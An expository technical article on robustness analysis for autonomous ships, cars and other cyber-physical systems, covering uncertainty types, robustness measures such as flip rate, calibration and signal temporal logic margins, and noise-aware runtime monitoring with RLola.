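# Robustness analysis of reasoning systems in autonomous vehicles, vessels and other cyber-physical systems

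## What it means for a decision to be robust

A cyber-physical system is a set of computers, sensors and actuators that together control a physical process. Self-driving cars, unmanned ships, drones and the heating controls of a large building are examples. The reasoning system is the part that chooses actions by drawing conclusions from sensor data and stored knowledge. Robustness analysis is the study of whether those choices stay acceptable when the sensor data contain errors or the system's models of the world are inaccurate. Control engineers, software verifiers and machine learning researchers all practise some form of it, but they have no common definition. Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, called coverage of the subject "fragmentary" when it announced a meeting of the disciplines involved.

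### From sensor to action

An automated ship has one rule: alter course if another vessel is going to pass within 500 m. A vessel approaches that would pass 540 m away if neither ship turned. Under the rule, the ship should hold course. Its computer estimates the passing distance from radar, with a random error whose standard deviation is 50 m (for bell-shaped errors, about two thirds of estimates lie within 50 m of the truth). Because the 40 m margin is smaller than the typical error, some estimates will fall below 500 m and trigger a turn.

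Several steps produce that reading. The radar measures the range and bearing of an echo. A tracking filter combines successive measurements into an estimate of the other vessel's position, speed and heading. A recognition step decides what the echo is, since a buoy and a tanker must be treated differently. An inference step then calculates how close the vessels will pass. If **r** is the position of the other vessel relative to the ship and **v** its relative velocity, and both vessels hold course and speed, they are closest at time t\* = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², and the passing distance is d = |**r** + **v**t\*|. The computer compares d with 500 m and either leaves the rudder alone or moves it. A turn changes the vessels' relative position and motion, so the next radar measurement depends on this decision.

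Errors change size along this chain. For example, when the other vessel is 5 km away, a one-degree error in the estimated direction of relative motion shifts the calculated passing distance by about 87 m.

Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains why the middle of the chain has become the difficult part. A conventional controller uses accurate models over short time scales, in an environment that its designers have bounded. An autonomous system must interpret its measurements itself, often with models learned from data, and it plans much further ahead, where predictions are less certain.

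### Kinds of reasoning system

Rule-based systems apply if-then statements to a stream of data, often over a time window ("if the range has fallen in each of the last five radar sweeps, the vessel is approaching"). *Ontology-Based Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) works through a case in which an attack forces a camera to record at 25 frames per second. The rules imply that the camera drops frames, the system no longer meets a functional requirement, and the navigation system shuts down. An engineer can inspect every step of such a derivation. The weakness is that rule-based systems give a conclusion derived from a false fact the same weight as one derived from a true fact.

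Probabilistic models assign a probability to each possible state of the world, update it with every reading by Bayes' rule, and select the action with the lowest expected loss. A single odd reading then shifts the probabilities a little and need not add or remove a conclusion. But the result depends on estimates, such as how often the radar misses a small boat.

A neuro-symbolic system uses neural networks to recognise facts and explicit rules to reason over them. The network might output "fishing vessel, 0.8", and the designer has to decide whether the rules receive the confidence score or only the label. If they receive only the label, the system cannot account for the network's uncertainty when it applies the rules.

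Some recent planners give a description of the scene, or the camera images themselves, to a language model, which writes out its reasoning and then a manoeuvre. A robustness analysis has to check both the reasoning and the manoeuvre, because a disturbed input can change either one without changing the other.

### Which errors average out

Pinto distinguishes two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in what the sensor observes, like thermal noise, and nobody can reduce it at the source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The difference matters in practice when a system combines many readings.

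Averaging repeated sensor readings reduces random noise but not a constant offset. The mean of n independent readings, each with standard deviation σ, has standard deviation σ/√n. For a car's distance sensor with a σ of 2 m, the mean of 100 readings of a stationary object therefore has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If every reading also contains a constant offset b, the root-mean-square error of the mean is √(b² + σ²/n). With an offset of 1 m, the same sensor's error is about 1.02 m after 100 readings and still about 1 m after a million. A tracking filter that assumes noise centred on zero will nonetheless calculate an ever smaller uncertainty for the wrong value.

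Partly shared noise lies between these cases. If every pair of readings has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.25, averaging more readings from the 2 m sensor cannot reduce the standard deviation of the mean below 1 m.

Averaging also doesn't remove delay, and can add to it. A car closing on an obstacle at 30 m/s has moved 3 m by the time a measurement is a tenth of a second old. If the computer smooths the noise by averaging the past second of measurements, the result describes the situation half a second ago, when the car was 15 m farther from the obstacle. When readings are lost, the filter must extrapolate, which does little harm if the gaps are short and scattered, but heavy rain or glare produces long gaps. Pinto also distinguishes a sensor that stops from one that keeps delivering wrong values, since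 the two faults need different detection methods.

An object is either a buoy or a boat, so an error in classifying it cannot be small. A network that mistakes a half-hidden fishing boat for a buoy will probably do so again in the next frame, because the picture has hardly changed, so a majority vote over ten frames adds little. Engineers of redundant hardware call this problem common mode failure. According to Pinto, the designers of the Boeing 777's primary flight controls used different processors, programming languages and compilers so that one fault would not disable all the channels at once.

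When probabilities are uncertain, the error is in the model. Suppose a designer assumes that the radar misses 2% of small boats, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Finding the true rate requires data on the misses, which more readings on the same voyage do not provide. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead leaves such probabilities open and checks whether a guarantee holds for every value in the uncertainty set.

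A wrong model of motion leads to wrong predictions. If a program assumes constant speed while the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s², the predicted position is off by 6 m after two seconds and 24 m after four. Better measurements of past motion do not help much, because the error grows with the square of the time ahead. *EvTL* (2022) gives the example of a drone that plans a path around obstacles and meets an unexpected gust of wind. The drone's designers had to approximate the physics of the air to make the computation feasible.

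### Robust to what, in which respect, by which standard

Testing whether a decision is robust requires choosing a set of perturbations, a decision or outcome to observe, and a specification. Perturbations are specified changes to the input or the model, such as noise up to some size, fog or an altered probability. The specification states precisely what the system must do. Let x be the undisturbed situation, Δ the set of perturbations, F(x, δ) the outcome under perturbation δ, and φ the specification. The system is robust at x if F(x, δ) satisfies φ for every δ in Δ. When the perturbations have known probabilities, it is often more useful to require only that F(x, δ) satisfy φ with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε.

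In the ship example, bell-shaped noise has no largest value, so some possible reading always falls below 500 m and the "for every δ" version fails. An analyst must either cut the noise off at a stated size or use the weaker, probabilistic version.

Prabhakar's *CAREER* project on robust verification at Kansas State University defines the perturbations, outcome and specification for a self-driving car. The perturbations are the rounding of sensor data, the gaps between samples, and delays in sensing, actuation and communication. The outcome is the car's path, and the specification is that the car stays in its lane.

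Whether a decision counts as robust can depend on which outcome is measured. Suppose noise makes a ship turn away when it should have held course. The system looks fragile if the measured outcome is the command, because the noise changed it. But if the outcome is the distance at which the vessels pass, and the specification requires more than 500 m, the unnecessary turn probably did not violate it.

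The specification need not be all or nothing either. Tabuada, in *A Science of CPS Robustness*, starts from the usual form of a specification, which is that if an assumption A about the environment holds, the system guarantees G. In ordinary logic, this implication is true whenever A is false, whatever the system does. A car whose specification assumes visibility above 100 m could therefore swerve off the road at 99 m and still conform. Tabuada looks for a logic in which a small violation of A leads to no more than a small violation of G. *RobTL* (2022) takes a related approach and treats robustness as a property of how the distance between disturbed and undisturbed behaviour develops over time. A brief wobble and a steady drift can then receive different verdicts even if they reach the same size.

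Accuracy differs from robustness in that it is the share of correct answers on some collection of cases. A detector that is right in 98% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones is more accurate in good weather than a detector that scores 94% and 92%, but less robust to fog. Safety is broader than both because it concerns harm from any cause, including causes that Δ and φ omit. For example, a car can keep its lane under every delay on Prabhakar's list and still hit a lorry parked in that lane.

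### When the decision ought to change

A robust system must change its decision when conditions require it, so robustness cannot be measured only by how seldom a perturbation changes the decision. A computer that always outputs "hold course" would get a perfect score on that measure, but it would also hold course in thick fog with a failing radar, when a competent officer would slow down.

The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, specify which vessels must give way and how. They contain no figure like the 500 m in the example, which stands for a limit that an operator might set. The rules date from 20 October 1972 and have been in force since 15 July 1977, according to *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The 41 rules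 cover steering, lights and sound signals, among other things, and apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate.

The US inland version of Rule 7, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Risk of collision (Rule 7)*, requires a vessel to use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, and "if there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist". It forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information. It also contains a simple test that a computer could run, quoted in FindLaw's *Risk of collision*: risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. Rule 19, in the text from the US Coast Guard's Navigation Center, applies in restricted visibility and requires a safe speed adapted to the conditions and, on power-driven vessels, engines ready for immediate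 manoeuvre.

Crews often fail to adapt in this way. The Japan Transport Safety Board analysed 91 collisions in fog involving 157 vessels. It listed improper radar lookout as a cause for 81 vessels and a breach of the fog rule for 74, counting some vessels under several causes. The figures cover only ships that collided, so they do not measure how much a breach raises the risk.

Under the specification "turn only if the true distance is below 500 m", the ship in the example makes a mistake by turning at 540 m. But a reading close to the limit with a 50 m error is arguably a case of doubt under Rule 7, and a specification built on that rule would then favour the turn. A good specification has to define what the system should do given both the facts and the quality of its information. It can then penalise a ship that switches back and forth between two courses because of noise without penalising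 one that slows down because its radar has degraded.

### Robust reasoning and robustness analysis

In *Robust Reasoning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Håkansson, Saad and colleagues (2021) address incomplete, skewed, contradictory or redundant data, which can lead a machine into inconsistent or unreasonable movements. They divide robust reasoning into two abilities. The first is drawing conclusions from whatever data are available, using classical and non-classical reasoning strategies. The second is acting and reacting safely in a changing environment, which robustness analysis supports by supplying options for action and evaluating alternative decisions. They therefore treat robustness analysis as a working part of the system, whereas most engineers would think of it as a check on a finished design.

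Their evidence is a comparison of existing strategies, algorithms and analyses by applicability, benefits and drawbacks. They conclude that robust reasoning can handle dynamic environments and that combining it with robustness analysis can support robust behaviour. The comparison helps a designer choose a method, but it cannot establish how often a particular ship or car will decide correctly under a stated amount of noise. No one could test the two-part definition without first making the three choices above.

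*RAMARL* (Saad and Håkansson, 2022) combines robustness analysis with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agents can adapt to a changing environment but often need a great deal of training experience. As they interact with their surroundings, robustness analysis identifies vulnerabilities and suggests robust actions in place of the optimal ones that reinforcement learning alone would choose.

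The action with the best average result may not be the most robust, as an invented example shows. Action A scores 10 points in normal conditions and loses 20 if a sensor fails, while action B scores 8 in normal conditions and 6 if the sensor fails. If the sensor fails 5% of the time, A has the higher average, 8.5 against 7.9, but a planner that considers only the worst case picks B. B also has the better average if the failure rate exceeds about 7%, so the choice of A depends on the 5% estimate being right. In CORDIS's *Risk-aware AI makes underwater robots more reliable*, a researcher in the EU-funded REMARO project makes the same criticism of averages, saying that planning for the expected collision risk or battery use is often too optimistic. The project's method therefore generates many plans and picks one that should reliably achieve the result. Worst-case planning, however, can be too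 cautious, since a ship's safest plan is to stay in port if the set of perturbations is large enough.

Saad and Håkansson report that their infrastructure can enable reliable operation with the flexibility to adapt, but their abstract gives no figure for the improvement. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that policies robust to noise in the actions of all agents may fail when noise affects the observations of a single agent. They ran more than 82,620 experiments across four environments and 13 types of uncertainty. Under mild uncertainty, tuning the agents for better cooperation also made them more robust, but this link weakened as the perturbations grew stronger. The study did not test RAMARL, but its findings are a reason to want separate figures for each perturbation and to doubt general claims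 that a learning system is robust when the perturbations are not stated.

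## Measures of robustness

Engineers mainly use six measures of robustness. Each requires different information about the system, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision. The automated ship illustrates most of the six. In this example, another vessel will pass 540 m away, the ship should turn only if the passing distance is below 500 m, and its estimates of this distance have a random error with a standard deviation of 50 m.

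### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Let D(x) be the decision on input x. The smallest perturbation that changes the decision has size

r(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : D(x + δ) ≠ D(x) },

where ‖δ‖ is a measure of size that the tester chooses, such as the largest error in any one reading. For the ship, r is 40 m, because an estimate more than 40 m too low falls below the limit. The tester needs to be able to run the system on altered inputs, but doesn't need to know which decision is correct.

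Measured robustness depends on where in the processing chain the tester adds the error. A 40 m difference in passing distance corresponds to an error of 0.46° in the estimated direction of relative motion when the other vessel is 5 km away, and 1.2° when it is 2 km away. A tester who measures the error in degrees would therefore rate the same decision as more than twice as robust at 2 km.

The size of r also does not measure how often such errors occur. For this radar, an error of 40 m is routine. If the standard deviation were 10 m, a reading would be at least 40 m too short only about three times in 100,000, but r would still be 40 m. In complicated systems, r is also hard to find. If a tester tries a thousand perturbations and the smallest one that changes the decision measures 60 m, then r is at most 60 m, but only a proof can rule out a smaller perturbation that also changes the decision.

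### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the decision:

flip rate = (number of cases i with D(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ D(xᵢ)) / N.

This measure requires N cases and a way to run the system on each with and without the perturbation. As with r, nobody has to label the correct decisions, so the measure takes little work to apply.

For the ship, the expected flip rate is the chance that a reading falls below 500 m. The reading must be at least 40 m too low, which is 0.8 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of this is about 21%. If the computer averages four independent readings, the standard deviation falls to 25 m, so the same 40 m is 1.6 standard deviations and the chance drops to about 5.5%. Acting on each of the four readings separately would be much worse, since the chance that at least one triggers a turn is about 61%.

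Averaging does not remove a constant offset, such as the one in the car's distance sensor described earlier. If an offset lowers every reading by 60 m, the readings centre on 480 m, which is below the limit. A single reading then triggers the unnecessary turn 66% of the time, the mean of four readings 79% of the time, and the mean of 100 readings almost always.

A flip rate depends heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose a log contains 1,000 encounters. In 950 of them the vessels pass several kilometres apart, and the other 50 resemble the example. The flip rate is about 1% over the whole log but 21% over the 50 close encounters. The measure also counts every change as a fault. If the undisturbed system misclassifies a buoy as a boat and noise happens to correct the error, the flip rate still goes up.

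For a planner built on a language model, it makes sense to count changes of manoeuvre separately from changes of stated reason. Many of these models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same input differently. A tester should therefore also run the unperturbed input twice, to see how many changes occur without any perturbation.

### Probability of meeting the specification

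With F(x, δ) as the outcome under perturbation δ and φ as the specification, the third measure is

p(x) = P( F(x, δ) satisfies φ ).

This measure requires a specification and a probability distribution for the perturbations. Under the specification "turn only if the true distance is below 500 m", the ship scores 79% with one distance reading and 94.5% with the mean of four readings. Under the specification "the vessels pass more than 500 m apart", it scores nearly 100% in both cases, provided it turns away from the other vessel.

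The 94.5% figure depends on the assumed error distribution, in which the four errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of their mean is 33 m instead of 25 m, and the probability falls to 89%. Averaging more readings with the same correlation could not raise it above 94.5%. A tester who estimates the probability from a limited number of runs also needs a confidence bound. Finally, p does not measure how severe a failure is, so passing at 499 m counts the same as a collision.

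### Lost performance and stated confidence

Some systems produce a score, such as the share of objects detected, and the natural measure is then how much of the score they lose:

relative loss = (score on clean input − score on disturbed input) / score on clean input.

Of the two detectors compared earlier, the one that falls from 98% to 60% in fog loses 39% of its performance, and the one that falls from 94% to 92% loses 2%. This relative loss does not show how well a detector performed to begin with. A detector that falls from 50% to 49% also loses 2%, but it misses about half of the objects with or without fog. Tests of driving models often report relative scores like this one, so readers also need the absolute scores to judge how well a model performs.

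Calibration concerns the confidence that a system attaches to its conclusions. Among all the cases in which a calibrated system states 80% confidence, it is right in 80%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b |,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and the sum runs over all bins. This needs numerical confidences and the correct answer for every case.

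The ship with the 60 m offset is an example of bad calibration. After 100 readings, its filter computes a passing distance of about 480 m with an uncertainty of 5 m. It therefore gives a probability of more than 99.99% that the vessel will pass closer than 500 m, but the vessel passes at 540 m.

A low calibration error on pooled data can hide overconfidence in less common conditions. Suppose 90% of a detector's images are clear and 10% are foggy, and it is right on 98% of the clear images and 60% of the foggy ones. Its overall accuracy is about 94%. If its confidence is 94% on every image, its calibration error on the pooled data is almost zero, but it is overconfident by 34 percentage points in fog.

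### Signal temporal logic and its margin

None of the measures so far deals well with rules that extend over time, such as "keep at least 500 m away throughout the encounter". Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for such rules, in 2004 (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, 2026). Its basic formulas are comparisons of the form f(x) ≥ 0, such as d − 500 ≥ 0 for a distance d in metres. The words "not", "and" and "or" combine these comparisons, and the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" apply them over a time window.

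A plain yes or no discards information, because a ship that passes at 501 m and one that passes at 5 km both obey the rule. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore asked how far a recorded signal is from the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. They measured the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment, and gave it a positive sign if the recorded signal satisfies the rule and a negative sign if it doesn't. Since the set of all satisfying signals is generally impossible to compute, they also defined a recursive estimate. They worked in a related language, metric temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the recursion for STL. Write M(φ, t) for the margin of rule φ at time t (the literature usually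 writes ρ):

- M(f(x) ≥ 0, t) = f(x(t))
- M(not φ, t) = −M(φ, t)
- M(φ and ψ, t) = min( M(φ, t), M(ψ, t) )
- M(φ or ψ, t) = max( M(φ, t), M(ψ, t) )
- M(always φ, t) = the minimum of M(φ, t′) over all t′ in the window
- M(eventually φ, t) = the maximum of M(φ, t′) over all t′ in the window
- M(φ until ψ, t) = the maximum, over all t′ in the window, of min( M(ψ, t′), the minimum of M(φ, t″) from t up to t′ )

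*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) describes this min/max version as still the most common in testing and monitoring.

Suppose the ship's log shows separations of 900, 640, 540 and 610 m during the encounter, and the rule is "always at least 500 m". Subtracting 500 m gives 400, 140, 40 and 110 m. The margin for an "always" rule is the smallest of these, +40 m. If the third separation had been 480 m, the margin would have been −20 m.

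Calculating the margin for "until" takes more steps. Koll and colleagues work through a signal with the values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at 0, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. The rule requires the signal to stay at or above 0 until some moment between 4 and 9 seconds from the start when it is below 10. Only the samples at 5 and 7 seconds fall in that window. At 5 seconds the signal is 11, which is 1 above the limit of 10, so this sample scores −1. At 7 seconds the signal is 12 below the limit, and its lowest earlier value was 3 above 0, so this sample scores the smaller number, 3. The margin is the higher of the two scores, +3.

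If each logged separation is wrong by less than 40 m, the ship's verdict cannot be reversed, because the true third separation is more than 540 − 40 = 500 m and the other logged separations are larger. The argument extends to every STL rule, because changing each number in a list by less than e changes the minimum and the maximum by less than e, and reversing signs does not affect the size of a change. Donzé and Maler state the general result as a theorem, though *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) points out that they gave no formal proof. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a version for comparisons in which f changes at a limited rate, where the margin changes by at most a constant times the largest error in the signal.

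The guarantee covers a constant offset as well as random noise, since only the size of the error matters. But the error must stay within a fixed limit, and Gaussian noise has no such limit. If the logged separations have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 50 m, all four errors stay below 40 m in only about 11% of logs. The margin doesn't guarantee the verdict in the other 89%, though the verdict may well be right.

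The recursion underestimates the distance for some rules. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and a rule that it must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by 2 before it broke the rule. But the recursion computes the slack for each range separately, which is 1 in both cases, and returns 1. They prove that the recursion gives the exact distance for a satisfied rule that contains only "always", "and" and simple comparisons, like the ship's rule.

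The robustness value in the STL version also depends on how an engineer writes the comparison. The conditions d − 500 ≥ 0 and d² − 250,000 ≥ 0 hold for the same distances, but at 540 m they return 40 and 41,600. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by measuring how far the signal itself is from the boundary.

A log also omits what happened between its entries. If the ship's four entries are a minute apart and the separation can change by up to 5 m/s, the vessels could have been as close as 425 m between the third and fourth. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which the samples are enough to judge the whole signal. Roughly, the signal must be unable to change by more than the margin between samples, and the samples must be close enough together for the rule's time windows.

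### Two rules with different units

Suppose the operator adds a rule that the ship must always stay within 30° of its planned course, and the logged deviations are 0°, 10°, 25° and 12°. The slack is 30°, 20°, 5° and 18°, so the margin of the new rule is 5°. The recursion computes the margin of both rules together as the smaller of 40 m and 5°, which it treats as 5. If the engineer had entered distances in kilometres, the margins would have been 0.04 and 5, and the combined margin 0.04, so the choice of unit affects which rule determines the score.

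Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues note in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) that a margin over signals with different physical units has no direct physical interpretation. Their own, more expressive logic has the same limitation. The margin's sign is still valid, because the minimum of the two slacks is positive only if both are.

The minimum also reflects only the worst moment of the rule with the smallest margin. With distances in metres, the combined margin would still be 5 if the vessels had never come within 2 km of each other. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) describes two effects called "masking", where the satisfaction of other parts of a rule contributes nothing to the score, and "locality", where the signal at a single moment determines the score. Both make it harder for software to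 improve a plan step by step, because most changes to the plan do not change the score.

### Normalised margins

Margins in different units can be compared by dividing each by a typical range before taking the minimum, and Chalupa and colleagues recommend using known operating limits for this. The result still depends on the ranges the engineer chooses, because they determine how many metres count as much as one degree. Dividing the ship's distance margin by 500 m and its course margin by 30° gives 0.08 and 0.17, which makes distance the critical rule. If the distance is divided by 200 m instead, its margin becomes 0.20 and the course rule is critical again.

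Normalising by too large a range also causes problems. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) examined road traffic rules, including the condition that two vehicles are in the same lane. The normalising constant had to be large enough to cover vehicles very far apart sideways, which are rare in the data, so nearly all the normalised margins were close to zero.

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses the hyperbolic tangent to squeeze margins into the range from −1 to 1. A signal that stays between −3 and 3 can satisfy neither x ≥ 10 nor x ≥ 10,000,000, but its margins for the two conditions are vastly different. The hyperbolic tangent brings both close to −1. Applied directly to the ship's distances in metres, however, it would map both 40 and 400 to practically 1.

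Scaling can also change the ranking of two records. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) notes that a signal may be closer to breaking a rule as a proportion of its possible range but not in absolute terms. This matters when testers use the margin to guide an automated search for failures.

### Averaged margins

Averaging addresses masking and locality by letting every moment and every part of the rule contribute. A plain average of the slacks will not do, because a good moment can cancel a violation. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta therefore use different formulas for satisfied and broken rules. They first scale all signals to the range from −1 to 1. If the scaled slack ηᵢ is positive at all N moments, "always" receives the score

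(∏ (1 + ηᵢ))^(1/N) − 1.

If any ηᵢ is zero or negative, the score is the sum of the negative values divided by N. The score then has the same sign as the min/max margin.

The table shows these scores for three logs of the ship. Distances range from 0 to 2,000 m, so each reading d contributes (d − 500)/2,000 under the scaling of Mehdipour and colleagues.

| Logged separations (m) | Min/max margin | Plain average of slack | Score of Mehdipour and colleagues |
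|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 640, 540, 610 | +40 m | +172.5 m | +0.084 |
| 540, 540, 540, 540 | +40 m | +40 m | +0.020 |
| 900, 640, 480, 610 | −20 m | +157.5 m | −0.0025 |

The first two logs have the same min/max margin, though most sailors would prefer the first. The third log's score under the plain average is well above zero, even though the ship broke the rule.

The averaged score does not guarantee that the rule still holds when errors are smaller than the score. A score of 0.084 corresponds to 168 m on this scale, but an error of 41 m in the third reading is enough to break the rule. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) makes the same distinction for a related score that sums the slacks. That score is suitable for comparing two signals, but not for answering questions about the worst disturbance.

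Averaging also dilutes violations. The score of −0.0025 in the table would shrink to −0.000025 if only one of 400 log entries were below 500 m. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) proposes a smooth measure for planning software that limits this effect. It guarantees the violating samples a minimum share of the weight. This minimum depends on how many violating samples there are and how far they lie beyond the rest, but not on the number of satisfactory samples.

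An engineer can also write duration into the rule. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* adds an operator that requires a condition to hold for a minimum total time within a window, even if interrupted. A similar rule for the ship's first log might require a separation of at least 600 m in three of the four entries. The third-largest separation is 610 m, so the rule holds with 10 m to spare. The ordinary error guarantee still applies.

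### Margins in time

Timing errors need a different margin. Donzé and Maler consider the rule that a signal must be positive at some point in a window, and draw three signals with the same peak. One is positive for most of the window, another spikes only briefly, and the third becomes positive just before the window ends. All three have the same min/max margin, but a slight delay would make the third violate the rule.

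The time margin is how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. Suppose a ship must begin its turn within 60 seconds of an alarm, and it begins after 52 seconds and keeps turning. A further delay of less than 8 seconds would not change the verdict, so the time margin against delay is 8 seconds. The time margin can also be combined with the ordinary margin. If the engineer counts the turn as begun only once it reaches a certain rate, the counted start is later and the time margin is less than 8 seconds.

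Donzé and Maler define one margin for events that come late and another for events that come early. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) points out that neither covers a record with both late and early events, and defines a combined margin that does. Sensors can also have different delays, for example when a radar lags by three seconds and a compass does not lag. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes shifting all signals by the same amount from shifting each by its own amount. The margin for a common shift is easier to compute, but it can overstate the tolerance for separate shifts. Neither of these two margins covers a clock that runs too fast or too slow.

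### From one record to the decision-maker

A margin is calculated only from a record of behaviour and a rule, so it evaluates the behaviour and not the decision-maker that produced it. Koll and colleagues built a version for outside testing firms in which the designer keeps the record secret, the tester keeps the rule secret, and the two jointly compute the margin without using the system's design. A ship that drifted past at 540 m with its computer switched off would receive the same +40 m as one that passed at that distance after assessing the situation correctly. If a rule applies only "whenever another vessel comes within 2 km", a ship that met no other vessel satisfies it without making a decision.

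A margin of 40 m guarantees robustness only to errors in the log after the event. It does not mean that the ship tolerates sensor errors of 40 m during the voyage, because an error in one reading can trigger a turn that changes every later separation, perhaps by hundreds of metres. The new behaviour has its own margin, which cannot be calculated from the old log.

Fainekos and Pappas extend the result from one record to a whole system. This requires showing that, under all the disturbances considered, the system's behaviour stays within some distance of the recorded behaviour. If the margin is larger than that distance, all of those behaviours satisfy the rule. For the ship, this would mean proving that no permitted radar error moves its path enough to change any separation by 40 m or more.

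Where such a proof cannot be obtained, a probability can be used instead. Donzé and Maler note that a probability applies to a set of behaviours, since a single behaviour either satisfies a rule or does not. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses many runs of a system to find a value that the margin of a new run should exceed with a chosen probability. In one example, a height must stay at or above 60 feet, with an allowed failure probability of 20%. The method is a form of conformal prediction and allows for some difference between the conditions of the earlier runs and those of the new one.

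## Proofs for systems with bounded sensor error

A proof covers every sensor error up to a stated size, including errors that no test has tried. Suppose the automated ship's estimate of the passing distance is never wrong by more than 30 m. If the true distance is 540 m, every estimate is at least 510 m, so a ship that turns only when the estimate is below 500 m holds its course. This conclusion may not hold if the error reaches 45 m or the program has another reason to turn. Every proof of this kind depends on an error bound and a model of the system.

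### An offset that cancels

If each distance reading can be wrong by up to 50 m, readings of 540 m and 600 m taken a minute apart do not prove that another vessel is moving away. The true distance was between 490 and 590 m at the first reading and between 550 and 650 m at the second, so the change could be anything from −40 m to +160 m. The vessel may have come closer, from 590 m to 550 m.

Now suppose that 40 m of each error is an unknown offset that both readings share, for example because of poor calibration, and only 10 m is random. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the offset, so the difference of 60 m is uncertain by only 20 m. The distance therefore grew by at least 40 m, even though each reading on its own is still uncertain by 50 m.

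Interval arithmetic, which replaces each reading with a range, cannot produce this proof because a range does not record where an error came from. For example, if a reading lies between 490 and 590, subtracting it from itself gives a range of −100 to 100, although the result must be 0. This is called the aliasing problem.

RLola avoids it. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, in *Stream-based Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, introduced this language in 2024 for writing monitors, which are programs that watch a running system and raise an alarm when it breaks a rule. RLola represents each source of error by a slack variable, a symbol for an unknown number between −1 and 1. With Δ for the shared offset and ε₁ and ε₂ for the random errors, the true distances are

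d₁ = 540 + 40Δ + 10ε₁

d₂ = 600 + 40Δ + 10ε₂

and their difference is

d₂ − d₁ = 60 + 10ε₂ − 10ε₁.

The terms in Δ cancel. Adding up the sizes of the remaining coefficients gives the uncertainty, 10 + 10 = 20 m.

The benefit depends on the calculation. The average of the two distances is 570 + 40Δ + 5ε₁ + 5ε₂, which is still uncertain by 50 m. Averaging does not remove the offset, and here it does not shrink the random part either, because a proof has to cover the case where both random errors have the same sign.

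### From readings to a verdict

An RLola specification consists of equations. Input streams carry the sensor readings, output streams calculate new values from them, and triggers compare those values with limits. The engineer declares one constant slack variable for a sensor's offset and a stream that supplies a fresh slack variable for every reading. At each step the monitor

1. records the new readings and creates the fresh slack variables,
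2. inserts them, and any values needed from the previous step, into the equations,
3. simplifies each result to a number plus multiples of slack variables,
4. works out the range of each result and checks the triggers.

Finkbeiner and colleagues consider a warehouse robot that calculates its position from the distances it has travelled. Each measured distance has a random error of up to 1 unit and a constant offset of up to 5. Suppose the robot measures 100 units on each of five moves, three to the right and two to the left, which puts its calculated position 100 units to the right of the start. The offsets on the two left moves cancel those on two of the right moves, leaving an error of up to 5 units, and the five random errors can add another 5. The robot is between 90 and 110 units to the right of the start. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation, so it adds 6 units of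 error for each move and gives a range of 70 to 130.

A range can lie entirely above a limit, entirely below it, or on both sides. Many monitors return "inconclusive" in the last case. RLola instead asks the engineer for an overlap percentage p. If a value x has the range from l to u, the statement "x is greater than c" counts as true when

(u − c) / (u − l) > p.

In the interval version of the distance example, growth lies between −40 and 160 m, so 80% of the range is above zero. "The distance grew" is therefore true for p = 0.5 and false for p = 0.9. An engineer who wants three verdicts (true, false and unknown) can make the comparison twice. With p = 0 it is true if growth is possible, and with p = 1 only if growth is certain. If the first comparison is true and the second is false, the verdict is unknown.

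The error model does not specify which values in the range are more likely, so the overlap is not a probability. At p = 0.5 the comparison only checks whether the midpoint of the range is above the limit, so the width of the range has no effect. The published warehouse specification uses 0.5 in both directions. As written, it raises an alarm whenever the position reported by the robot's positioning system differs at all from the midpoint of the calculated range.

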